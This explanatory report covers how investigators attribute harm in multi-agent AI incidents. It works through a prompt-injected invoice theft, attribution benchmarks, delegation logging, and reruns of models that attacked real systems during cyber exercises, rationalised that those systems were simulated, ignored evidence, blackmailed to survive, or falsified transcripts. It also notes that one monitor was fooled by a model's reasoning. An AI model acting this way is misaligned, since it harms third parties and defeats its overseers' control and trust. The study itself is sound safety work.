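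This rule gives an odd answer in the invoice theft. The payment would have gone to the supplier if either the payments agent had checked the new bank details or the coordinating agent had checked them before passing the invoice on. The coordinating agent acted first, so the rule assigns the fault to it, although the payments agent chose the account. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also states that only the model's own actions are candidates. Even a method with a perfect score would therefore never identify the thief's email or the manager's instruction.

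In 2025 tests, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer. The agent is easier to identify because a run has few agents and many steps, and because a reader can name the right agent for the wrong reason.

Results had improved considerably by October 2026. Zheng, Wu and colleagues gave the transcripts to several commercial models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). Jin and colleagues instead trained a classifier on a model's internal activations as it reads a transcript. The short runs in the table average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

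| Result | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Right agent, best commercial model (Zheng and colleagues) | 67% (Claude Opus 5) | 82% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Right step, best commercial model (Zheng and colleagues) | 52% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Right step, trained classifier (Jin and colleagues) | 45% | 33% |
| Right step, random guess (Jin and colleagues) | 16% | 6% |

The two groups used different sets of runs, so the table doesn't show that commercial models beat the classifier. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with a test set of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. If so, 39% is 11 of the 28 long runs, and one more correct answer would have added almost four points.

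Zheng and colleagues think that a model's activations contain more information about the faulty step than its answers do. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on a small model, Qwen 7B. When they asked the model directly, it named the right step in at most 14% of the short runs, but the probe found it in 48%. However, only the probe had learned from labelled examples, so some of the gain may come from learning where errors in this benchmark usually fall.

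### Shortcuts in the benchmarks

Who&When Pro, a larger successor, inserts an error at a known step, so the right answer isn't in dispute. Jin and colleagues' classifier found 91% of these errors. It had trained on other runs from the same benchmark, and even random guesses were right 26% of the time, so many of the runs must be short. *CoEvo-RSI*, a 2026 paper on improving agents, leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs on the grounds that attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

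Inserting an error can also leave a pattern in the transcript that reveals where the error is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that transcripts from a text-game agent in Who&When Pro contain no reasoning after the inserted error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time, without checking whether the step made sense.

A step's position alone can also be a strong clue. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that on every benchmark it examined, either always guessing the first step or always guessing the last does well. In one of its datasets, 14 of 34 failed runs on airline tasks had only one step, so any guess would have been right. In the invoice theft, guessing the last step would blame the bank connector, which only submitted the transfer it was given.

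These findings make the 91% a poor guide to real incidents. The scores on the long Who&When runs are probably a better guide, because the errors in those runs arose naturally and a random guess is rarely right.

### Full and partial logs

The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not what they read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from these logs. They built their own benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs, and included each agent's inputs, the tool logs and a description of the system's setup. They removed parts of this record to measure how much worse an AI reader became at attributing the failures.

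| What the reader had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |
| Full record, but not the correct answer to the task | 59% | 26% |

Inputs matter most for finding the step that caused the harm. If the company had kept only its agents' outputs, someone investigating the theft would see a request to pay $4,800 to the account ending 7731, but not the email containing the hidden text. The same request could have come from a mistyped account number or a genuine change of bank.

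The description of the system matters partly because Chen and colleagues hold a later agent responsible if it was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it. Suppose the company had a third agent to compare bank details with the supplier file, and that agent missed the mistake. The decisive error would then be the third agent's, and the investigator would need the design documents to know that the check was its job.

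Human experts disagree about these runs even with the full record. Before the annotators discussed the difficult cases, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several valid attributions, and finds that models do well when the scoring allows for several expert views. Accepting several attributions seems right for a developer, who can fix both the filter on incoming email and the missing check on bank details. It is less helpful to someone who has to assign blame, because two careful readers of the same log may name different agents.

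### Measuring how much of a chain survives

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose two measures that address authority more directly. For each action that matters to the company's policies, they start with the true responsibility chain, from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started the task. They then count how many links an auditor can recover from the log, working back from the executor to the first gap.

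Attribution completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain ÷ all relevant actions

Attribution chain depth = total links recovered ÷ all relevant actions

Here are four invented actions from the accounts manager's task.

| Action | True chain, working backwards | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Coordinating agent, manager | 2 of 2 |
| Open the supplier file | Payments agent, coordinating agent, manager | 2 of 3 |
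| Pay invoice 1182 | Bank connector, payments agent, coordinating agent, manager | 4 of 4 |
| Pay invoice 1183 | Bank connector, payments agent, coordinating agent, manager | 3 of 4 |

The auditor recovers two of the four chains in full, so attribution completeness is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. Attribution chain depth is (2 + 2 + 4 + 3) ÷ 4, or 2.75 links, compared with a true average of 3.25.

The average depth is 2.75 even though the chain for invoice 1183 is missing the manager, the one person the investigator is trying to find. If the log for this payment listed the bank connector and the manager but neither of the agents between them, the auditor would recover only one link before the gap. The average depth would fall to 2.25, even though the log would now contain the manager's name. Completeness is a more useful measure because it counts only chains that reach a person. But it weights every action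 equally, so a company could score well by recording a thousand harmless file reads and still lose the chain behind one payment.

Both measures also require knowing the true chain already, so an investigator can't calculate them for a real theft without first solving it. The measures suit a rehearsal, in which a company gives its agents a task and checks what its logs preserve.

Nian and colleagues report three sets of experiments, but none of them measures completeness or depth.

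- A security scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 findings, 64% of them about tools that accept unchecked input from the model. This is indirect evidence about attribution, and the raw count may exaggerate the problem. When a later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, automated sorting dismissed 90% of its 680 findings as likely false alarms.
- A checkpoint between agents and their tools blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds and wrote signed records. Those records captured the immediate executor but not the full chain behind it.
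- A method for cases with no logs hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the agent writes it. With the right key, an auditor could assign 82–87% of the tokens to the correct agent. In a harsher test without any agent names, accuracy was 22–24%, though the comparison methods reached at most 4%.

The second experiment is the most relevant to authority. If a log names only the executor, as the log in that experiment mostly did, all four actions in the table would have a depth of 1 and completeness would be zero. The hidden signal wouldn't fill that gap, because it shows which agent wrote a text, not who asked for it. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that their group developed all three tools and that nobody has yet used the framework for a complete audit of a deployed system.

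### Labelling each action with its delegation

An ordinary audit log is not enough to recover some delegation chains, as Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. Suppose the accounts manager asks the payments agent to pay invoices, and Carol, the company's other manager, asks the same agent to pay refunds that morning. The log lists each payment's time, agent, tool and amount, but not whose task it belonged to. It would be identical whether the agent made the $4,800 payment for the accounts manager or for Carol, so it cannot show which manager the payment was for.

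The proof applies to logs whose fields don't record delegation. A full transcript would often show whose authority the agent acted on, because the manager's request would appear a few lines above the payment. But companies may not keep full transcripts for long, and the record of one task can be spread across the logs of several tools.

Mishra and Sharad of Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log analysis software, propose adding the missing field when the action happens. A gateway between the agents and their tools gives each delegation an identifier and attaches it to every action taken under that delegation. If an agent passes part of the work to a sub-agent, the new delegation gets its own identifier and a link to its parent. The gateway also records the user, the agent, the tool and a standard verb such as "read", "write", "share" or "invoke". If it can't match an action to a delegation,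 it writes "unknown" instead of leaving the field empty.

The payment of invoice 1183 might then appear under delegation D-52, with D-51 as its parent and the accounts manager as the user. The investigator could list the whole task by searching for D-51 and its descendants. Unlike signed hops, these entries don't need to include the manager's actual request.

To test the idea, Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents doing three kinds of work: parallel tasks across several tools, tasks passed to sub-agents, and tasks with many retries. They compared the labels with three ways of guessing which actions belong together. The first uses trace identifiers, which software attaches to connected calls. The second uses closeness in time, and the third combines both with details such as the user and tool. The table gives medians for the three kinds of work in the order listed above.

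| Method | Share of a delegation's actions recovered | Groupings that fit the log |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifiers | 6%, 100%, 4% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Closeness in time | 100%, 100%, 100% | 169; 10,856; 130 |
| Combination | 100%, 100%, 100% | 1,543; 107,718; 1,107 |
| Delegation labels | 100%, 100%, 100% | 1, 1, 1 |

The second and third methods scored 100% on a measure that counts how many of the right actions a method finds but ignores how many wrong ones it includes. A method that groups together everything from the same morning can get the same score. Trace identifiers instead miss some of the right actions, because a single delegation often covers dozens of calls with no technical connection between them.

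The labels also score perfectly by design, because the gateway records the correct answer and the test checks whether it is there. The perfect score covers only actions that pass through the gateway, and in the simulation about a fifth did not. The simulation does measure how badly guesswork fails, at least under the conditions Mishra and Sharad chose. In a smaller test with real tool calls, the labels added 247 bytes per action and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls.

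Mishra and Sharad acknowledge the limit that matters most for the invoice theft. If injected text makes an agent act, the log still credits the action to the active delegation, because the agent used that delegation's authority. The $4,800 payment would appear under the accounts manager's name, next to the legitimate ones. The log would correctly show whose grant the agent was using, but someone who took it to show who wanted the payment would accuse the manager.

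They also suggest watching for changes in what a delegation does, such as its first write or its first use of more sensitive data. This could catch an agent that was supposed to summarise invoices but began paying them. It would probably miss this theft, because a payment to the account ending 7731 involves the same tool, verb and kind of resource as a payment to the supplier.

### From the payment back to a passage

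To find the thief, the investigator has to connect the payment to a particular passage in what the agent read. The benchmarks above score the step that a method names, not the passage behind it. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, the result for a method called MASPrism comes closest to testing passage tracing. MASPrism has a model read the finished transcript and looks for steps whose wording the model assigns a low probability. It then traces those steps back to a possible source using the model's attention weights, numbers that determine how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text.

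On Who&When, MASPrism's first guess was wrong in 66% of the short runs and in 95% of the long ones, where it did no better than random guessing. Attention weights are weak evidence of cause in any case, because a model can draw on a passage without changing its action, and the model reading the transcript may not be the one that acted.

Finding a planted instruction isn't enough to show that it caused the harm either, because models often ignore such instructions. Hu and colleagues cite tests in which these attacks succeeded against GPT-4, now an old model, at most 47% of the time.

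A more direct method is to change part of the record, run the agent again and see whether it still fails. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that nobody should blame an agent's history for a failure without such a rerun. In TraceElephant, letting the AI reader rerun the system from suspected steps raised its accuracy at identifying the step responsible from 30% to 33%. The gain may be small because the reader reran the system only from steps it had already picked out from the log.

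In the invoice theft, an ordinary text search would be a better start. If the hidden text is the only part of the agent's input that contains the digits 7731, the account number almost certainly came from there, since a model would be very unlikely to produce the thief's account number by chance. If the visible part of the invoice shows the same account, the search can't distinguish a hidden instruction from an ordinary forged invoice. It would also help little in a case like the deleted Replit database, where the harmful command contained no distinctive detail to search for.

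### How far the benchmarks resemble real incidents

The failures in Who&When and TraceElephant are ordinary mistakes that systems made while trying to answer questions or, in some TraceElephant runs, fix software problems. Nobody planted an email to mislead the agents or had a motive to edit the log afterwards, whereas agents at OpenAI had falsified parts of some transcripts. A long run in Who&When has about 29 steps, while some of OpenAI's transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Since accuracy falls as logs get longer, a model that identifies the right step in 39% of the benchmark's long runs could easily do worse on a real incident.

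Investigators also have no correct result to compare the run against. This is a minor handicap in the invoice theft, because the supplier can say which account the money should have gone to. It isn't clear what a correct run would have looked like for the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, since the operator had told it to blog and answer people as it saw fit. The logs in such a case may also be incomplete, and TraceElephant's results suggest that lacking either the correct result or full logs makes it harder to find the step where the run went wrong.

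Other parts of a real investigation can be easier than the benchmarks. The investigators at OpenAI traced nearly all the messages they sampled to the exact action that produced them, a far better result than any model's score for finding a decisive step in the long runs. This was easier because they were matching text rather than judging which of many actions caused a failure. Such matching is possible if the company kept records of who sent what to whom.

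A model's guesses can still save an investigator time. On one part of TraceElephant, Jin and colleagues' classifier ranked the right step first in 36% of runs and in its top five in 78%. Those runs are short enough that five random guesses would often include the right step too, so the benefit is smaller than it sounds. For the payments agent, a shortlist might well include the step where the agent read invoice 1183. The investigator would then have to check the email itself, the bank's record and the manager's original message, none of which depends on the model's judgement.

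## Experiments on why a model acted

In July 2026 Anthropic accepted that its models believed the real systems they attacked were part of the exercise, as the models had written. By September it had rerun parts of the transcripts with changes and no longer accepted this. Mythos 5, for example, kept attacking when researchers added evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing.

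The same doubt applies if the payments agent writes "the manager approved this". Experiments can't show whether the manager approved it, but they can help show whether that thought influenced the payment.

### Four methods

Anthropic's researchers started by reading the chain of thought alongside the actions, which number more than 2,000 in the longest transcript. A chain of thought doesn't include everything that influences a model, so researchers can miss the real reason for an action this way.

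The researchers also asked follow-up questions by cutting a transcript at a chosen point, adding a message from a human and sampling the model's reply. They can put the same question to hundreds of copies of the model this way. The wording affected the answers. "What's going on?" often got a different reply from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

In resampling, the researchers edited what the model had read or written and let it continue from there, to see whether it still took the harmful action. When a test ran for several steps, another Claude model simulated the tool results, which can't match the original environment perfectly. The earlier part of the transcript also stays in place, so a model may keep attacking partly because it has just read a long record of its own attacks.

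Finally, the researchers used two interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activations. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of English, but the paragraph can contain invented details. The template lens scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word, but single words are hard to interpret. Anthropic gives these results some weight when both tools indicate the same thing.

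Anthropic trusts the first two methods most because researchers have the most experience with them. That ranking is slightly surprising after July, since both methods depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly. Resampling doesn't depend on either, and it seems better for questions about cause. Models also did most of the grading, and nobody could check all of it by hand, so Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

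### Whether Opus 4.7 thought it had permission

The experiments on Claude Opus 4.7 come closest to addressing the question of authority. The model had taken about 1,800 actions on its assigned target before it found and attacked a real company with nearly the same name.

When researchers interrupted the attack to ask whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time. When they asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time and "unsure" the rest. When they asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to an unrelated company.

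The researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system. Every time, the model conceded that it had no permission. In one exchange, it first put the probability that it was authorised at 95%, because it took participation in an exercise with a defined target to be the authorisation. After the second question, it replied that it should have stopped as soon as it realised the system was real, and listed things it should not have done, including a request that had probably deleted a user's account.

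The concession is correct, but it is poor evidence of what the model had assumed during the attack. In the second question, researchers also asked what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant of authority, which practically gave it the answer. The model's unprompted reasoning is more informative. When researchers reran key moments without asking anything, the model questioned the system's ownership or its own permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

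The researchers also edited the transcript to see what would stop the attack.

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, bypass a login or scan | Any action against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A domain record showing a business several years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
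| An operator's note forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns in each row. If so, the fall from 69% to 23% is much too large to be due to chance, but the true rate for the row showing 0% could still be as high as about 6%.

Anthropic reads this as a sign that the model's actions depended on believing it was authorised. The reruns show that a prohibition changes what the model does. But a model that had never considered permission would also stop on reading "access prohibited", and the 1.5% suggests that this one seldom considered it. A model trained to follow its operator would also obey the operator's note, whatever it had assumed.

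An investigator can use the result without settling that. It suggests that one sentence in the prompt would probably have prevented the attack, which is relevant to how careful the testers were.

The early version of Opus 4.6 claimed authority even more readily. It told the researchers in every answer that it had authorisation, and never questioned this in its reasoning. The consistency of its answers is not further evidence that anyone had given permission.

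### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

During its attack on the public package store, Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet was simulated. To test whether it could have recognized that the system was real, the researchers showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly treated what it saw as real in three cases, or 1%.

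The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat because the researchers asked the copies directly. Nobody asked the model during the run, and 27% of the time it didn't address the question in its reasoning. But it attributed the results to the simulation 72% of the time, so there is still a large difference to explain.

The model's answers also changed during the run. Shortly after it committed to publishing a malicious package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. It then rose to about 40% after the software compacted the transcript, replacing earlier text with a summary to save space. What a model appears to believe can therefore depend on how its software shortens the transcript.

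Questioning a model can also change its answer. When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and it stopped or cut back in only 7%. In one exchange it lowered its estimate of the chance of harm from 5% to 1–2% or less, and called the original figure a lazy hedge. At least some of these answers can't have been honest reports of a stable belief.

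The most useful test was at action 67, just before the model committed to the plan. With extra evidence that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model reasoned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. That share should have fallen substantially if a belief that it was in a simulation had been driving the behaviour.

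The model did respond to reality to some extent. When researchers added a line saying outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own steps came after it. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues partly because it has already been doing the same thing.

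The interpretability results are weaker. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, but in 44 of these the autoencoder's description suggested that the surroundings were real. The autoencoder's descriptions also showed signs of rationalisation for 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions. Anthropic points out that these signs may be harmless, because the model was writing an argument for continuing and the autoencoder may simply have described that argument.

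### The UK institute's version of the test

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where they work. They reran Mythos 5 from just before the point where it had submitted malicious code to a real maintainer, and edited the summary of earlier work that it received. They added as many as 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. None of the reruns connected to the real internet.

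With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every rerun. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 reruns. As with Opus 4.7, a prohibition worked much better than facts about the target, though it is alarming that the prohibition ever failed. The two investigations aren't fully independent, because the institute and Anthropic shared findings as they worked.

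Other models showed a similar gap between words and actions. Six of the seven models the institute tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But the result depends on the question, since the gap was clear in only three models when researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these were honest mistakes, some should have supported the opposite conclusion. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers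 suspect that the bias was towards finishing the task but say that this is difficult to analyse.

### Whether reasoning text reflects what drives a model

Researchers had been finding gaps between models' reasoning and their decisions for several years before these incidents. A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor prefers answer B, and checks whether the model follows the hint without mentioning it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and others in which reasoning models that relied on such hints acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. Also in 2025, Anthropic traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), that the model sometimes made up a plausible argument for an answer it had been given.

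Those models are old now, and more recent work is mostly about when the reasoning matters. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates two conditions. Reasoning is sufficient if it contains the information that leads to the answer, and necessary if the model uses it to reach the answer. Text that meets only the first condition may be a justification for a decision the model made in another way, and an investigator can't tell from reading the text whether the model used it.

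Asking a model for better explanations doesn't seem to help much. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but their measured necessity barely changed, from 14.1% to 15.4%. The task was simple, judging whether text was positive or negative, but the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to log an agent's intent by telling it to write down its reasons.

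Reasoning text can affect a model's output, though. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three open models and compared 45,000 responses with and without them. The hints influenced the responses, but the models didn't report their influence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. METR (2026) found that the most advanced models relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks.

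This suggests that the reasoning of an agent that spends a day breaking into a network contains much of its real plan. But copying an account number from an invoice is easy, and the payments agent could do it without any reasoning. If its chain of thought mentions the supplier's new bank details, it might have made the same choice without that reasoning.

Some sentences in a chain of thought also matter more than others. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this on a fictional scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to save themselves. They took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four open models. For each sentence they generated 100 continuations without it, and kept regenerating if the same idea came back later. They then measured:

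importance of a sentence = D(outcomes with its content gone ‖ outcomes with the sentence kept)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, changing a 50% chance to 53% gives a divergence of about 0.002. Sentences that set out a plan for the blackmail had a larger effect.

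Mythos 5 fits this pattern. It needed a plan to get an email address and register an account, but it could carry out the plan without claiming that the internet was simulated. Investigators should probably trust an agent's reasoning about what it was trying to do more than its reasoning about why that was acceptable.

Investigators should also be careful about reading the reasoning first. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring models on the Mythos 5 transcript. With the chain of thought included, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because it took the talk of a simulation to mean that the actions were permitted. Without the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%.

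### Why a rerun can't explain one past act

A language model normally picks each piece of text partly at random, so two runs from the same point can end differently, and a transcript records only one possible run. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic reran the model from that moment, allowing up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original stop was not typical of its behaviour.

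Even the 5.5% is hard to interpret. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. If its decisions are closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The same problem affects questions about cause. Suppose the thief's invoice had openly shown the false account number and also contained hidden instructions to pay it. An investigator runs the payments agent 100 times with the hidden text and 100 times without it. The agent pays the thief in 60 of the runs with the text and 20 of the runs without it. On Hu and colleagues' measure, the hidden text contributes 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. At most 20 of the 60 payments would have happened anyway, so the text made the difference in at least two-thirds of them. The investigator can't tell from the reruns whether it made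 the difference in the one real payment.

We can be much more confident about why a model acted if the harmful act almost never happens without the suspected cause, such as when a thief's account number appears only in hidden text.

Where the rerun starts also matters. Macar and colleagues gave a model parts of the reasoning it had written under the influence of a hint, but without the hint itself. The more of this reasoning the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. An investigator who deletes the hidden text but keeps the reasoning that followed it could therefore underestimate the text's effect, so the rerun should start before the agent opens the invoice.

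The way researchers edit a transcript can also distort the result. In the same blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern had little effect on what the models did, but sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point sometimes eliminated the blackmail. So even if a handwritten edit to the reasoning changes nothing, the idea behind it may still matter. This problem is less of a concern for the Mythos 5 result, because the researchers changed tool results and the model's stated belief changed in response.

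When Anthropic added a neutral sentence to the start of its research model's reasoning, the model stopped in 14% of reruns, compared with 5.5% without the sentence. The difference could be chance, but editing itself may have caused it, so an edited run needs to be compared with a neutrally edited run as well as with the original.

### Retired models and vanished surroundings

Rerunning an incident requires the model that was involved, which the company may have withdrawn. OpenAI, for example, had withdrawn the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Using a different model can give the wrong answer. When Anthropic reran the step where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of reruns, while Claude Opus 5 held back in all of them. An investigator who had only Opus 5 might conclude that the transcript could not have led to an attack.

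Rerunning the model also requires recreating the environment it acted in. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an article on how to investigate models' motives, recommends saving at least the full message history and a copy of the file system. Those records don't include live services, such as the supplier's website or the bank's server, which will have changed by the time anyone reruns the payment. Investigators would have to make up the replies from those services.

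Newer models increasingly notice that their surroundings in a test are fake. In 89% of runs on a set of 100 simulated scenarios that the UK institute used, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reruns of the incident because they couldn't be confident in the results. Testing whether a model attacks because it thinks its surroundings are fake is circular, since in the test the surroundings really are fake.

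Repeated runs under the original conditions avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine (21%) of the institute's 43 runs with it. The runs used a real internet connection, without any edits or invented replies. A company whose agent makes one disastrous payment has no such runs to examine, unless the agent has handled similar invoices before.

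### Claims about intent

The same action can come from different motives. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more ordinary explanation. In one, a model solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The model was apparently confused about whether the problems or the shutdown instruction took priority, and the behaviour disappeared when researchers told it to prioritise the shutdown instruction.

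The article calls a harmful act misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. It describes an attempt to create two cases that look the same from outside. One agent repays a friend and also sends $500 to a nearly identical address, because its instructions include a hidden side task. The other sends money to the wrong address because researchers changed the friend's address everywhere in the text it reads. Payment records alone wouldn't be enough to tell these agents apart. An investigator would also need their instructions and inputs, and perhaps reruns with the right address restored.

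Reruns can support fairly firm claims about what makes a model more or less likely to act. For example, Opus 4.7 was far less likely to attack when a notice forbade it, and realistic evidence alone did little to deter Mythos 5. If the act almost never happens without a particular input, investigators can also use reruns to identify the cause of a single incident. Both uses require the original model, a faithful copy of what it read, and enough reruns to rule out chance.

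Claims that a model knew it was doing wrong are much weaker. For Mythos 5, they rest on the copies' readings of the evidence, the contradictory answers, and faint signals in the activations. Together, these results make it reasonable to doubt that the model sincerely believed in the simulation, but they don't establish what it believed instead. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

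None of these experiments can establish that someone authorized an action if the record doesn't show it. The accounts manager's wishes affect a rerun only through the words the agent received. If those words were "pay supplier invoices under $5,000", the investigator could learn how often the model interprets them as covering payments to a new bank account, but would have to ask the manager whether that was the intent.

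## From a recorded grant to legal responsibility

A court can hold a company to a payment without finding out what anyone there intended, mainly under agency law, the rules for when one person's act binds another. These rules sometimes bind people who never made a recorded grant. Judges developed them for human representatives such as sales staff and brokers. Lawyers call such a person an agent, but "representative" avoids confusion with AI agents.

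### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

US courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. Under the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a representative has actual authority if, when they act, the principal's words or conduct give them good reason to believe that the principal wants the act done.

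Suppose the company had employed a clerk instead of the payments agent. The manager asks for invoices under $5,000 to be paid, and the clerk pays $4,800 to the account listed on a well-forged invoice. The clerk probably had actual authority, even though the manager would have stopped the payment. If the invoice had looked suspicious, the clerk probably didn't have that authority. A court would therefore need to see what the clerk read as well as what the manager wrote.

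Actual authority ends when the representative learns that the principal has withdrawn it, or when circumstances should make it clear that the principal no longer agrees. A standing instruction from January could lapse without anyone revoking it, for example if the company had stopped trading with the supplier. The law usually doesn't require a grant to be in writing, so a missing record doesn't prove that nobody granted authority.

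Apparent authority exists when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone acts for the principal. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes an old case in which Thomas Edison's company privately told its booking agent to promise singers payment only out of the revenue from their recitals. The agent promised unconditional fees, which were normal in the trade, and the court held the company to them. A signed copy of the private limit would have proved that the agent exceeded it, but the company would still have had to pay.

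The outsider's belief has to be reasonable, though. CSX Transportation sued Recovery Express after a man took railcars for scrap and his cheque for about $116,000 bounced. He had no position at the company but used one of its email addresses. The court ruled in 2006 that an address alone didn't make it reasonable to think he could buy railcars for the company, since otherwise even a night watchman with an email account could bind it. A working login to a company's bank account suggests much more authority than an email address.

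A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that this binds the principal as if the authority had existed at the time. Suppose a clerk orders $900 of paper that nobody asked for, and the manager replies, "Fine, we'll keep it." An investigator who looked only for a grant before the order would correctly find none, but would reach the wrong legal conclusion. The manager's later messages matter too, and their timestamps show whether the approval came before or after the act.

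Ratification also has limits. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* reports a case about an advertising text message in which the court held that companies could not ratify the act of a sender that was not their agent. If software can't legally be an agent, ratification may not strictly apply to what it does, although a company that keeps the paper would probably still have to pay for it.

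### Software as a tool

DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement, thinks a computer program can't be an agent because it isn't a person with rights and obligations. She compares it to a typewriter or fax machine. Employers can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who goes on a "frolic" of their own, but she argues that the user of a malfunctioning program has no such defence.

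She wrote that about twenty years ago, when programs did far less. According to Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), DeMott takes the same view of today's AI agents in a forthcoming article. She holds that an AI agent is a tool that its developer creates and its user deploys, and that it is not the legal agent of either.

DeMott's view makes a delegation chain much simpler to analyze. Under the Restatement, a human representative needs authority to appoint a sub-agent and is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. On DeMott's view, the coordinating agent, the payments agent and the bank connector are all equipment the company uses. Records of the hops between them can help show what went wrong, but a court wouldn't need those records to connect the payment to the company.

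Other scholars find agency law useful for thinking about AI agents. Kolt (2026) uses it to identify problems of discretion, loyalty and unequal information, but doubts that ordinary monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that law and computer science both have ways to handle vague instructions, but that computer scientists have neglected loyalty and the interests of third parties. An investigator can use these ideas without treating software as a person, for example by asking what a sensible clerk would have understood by the payments agent's instruction to "pay supplier invoices".

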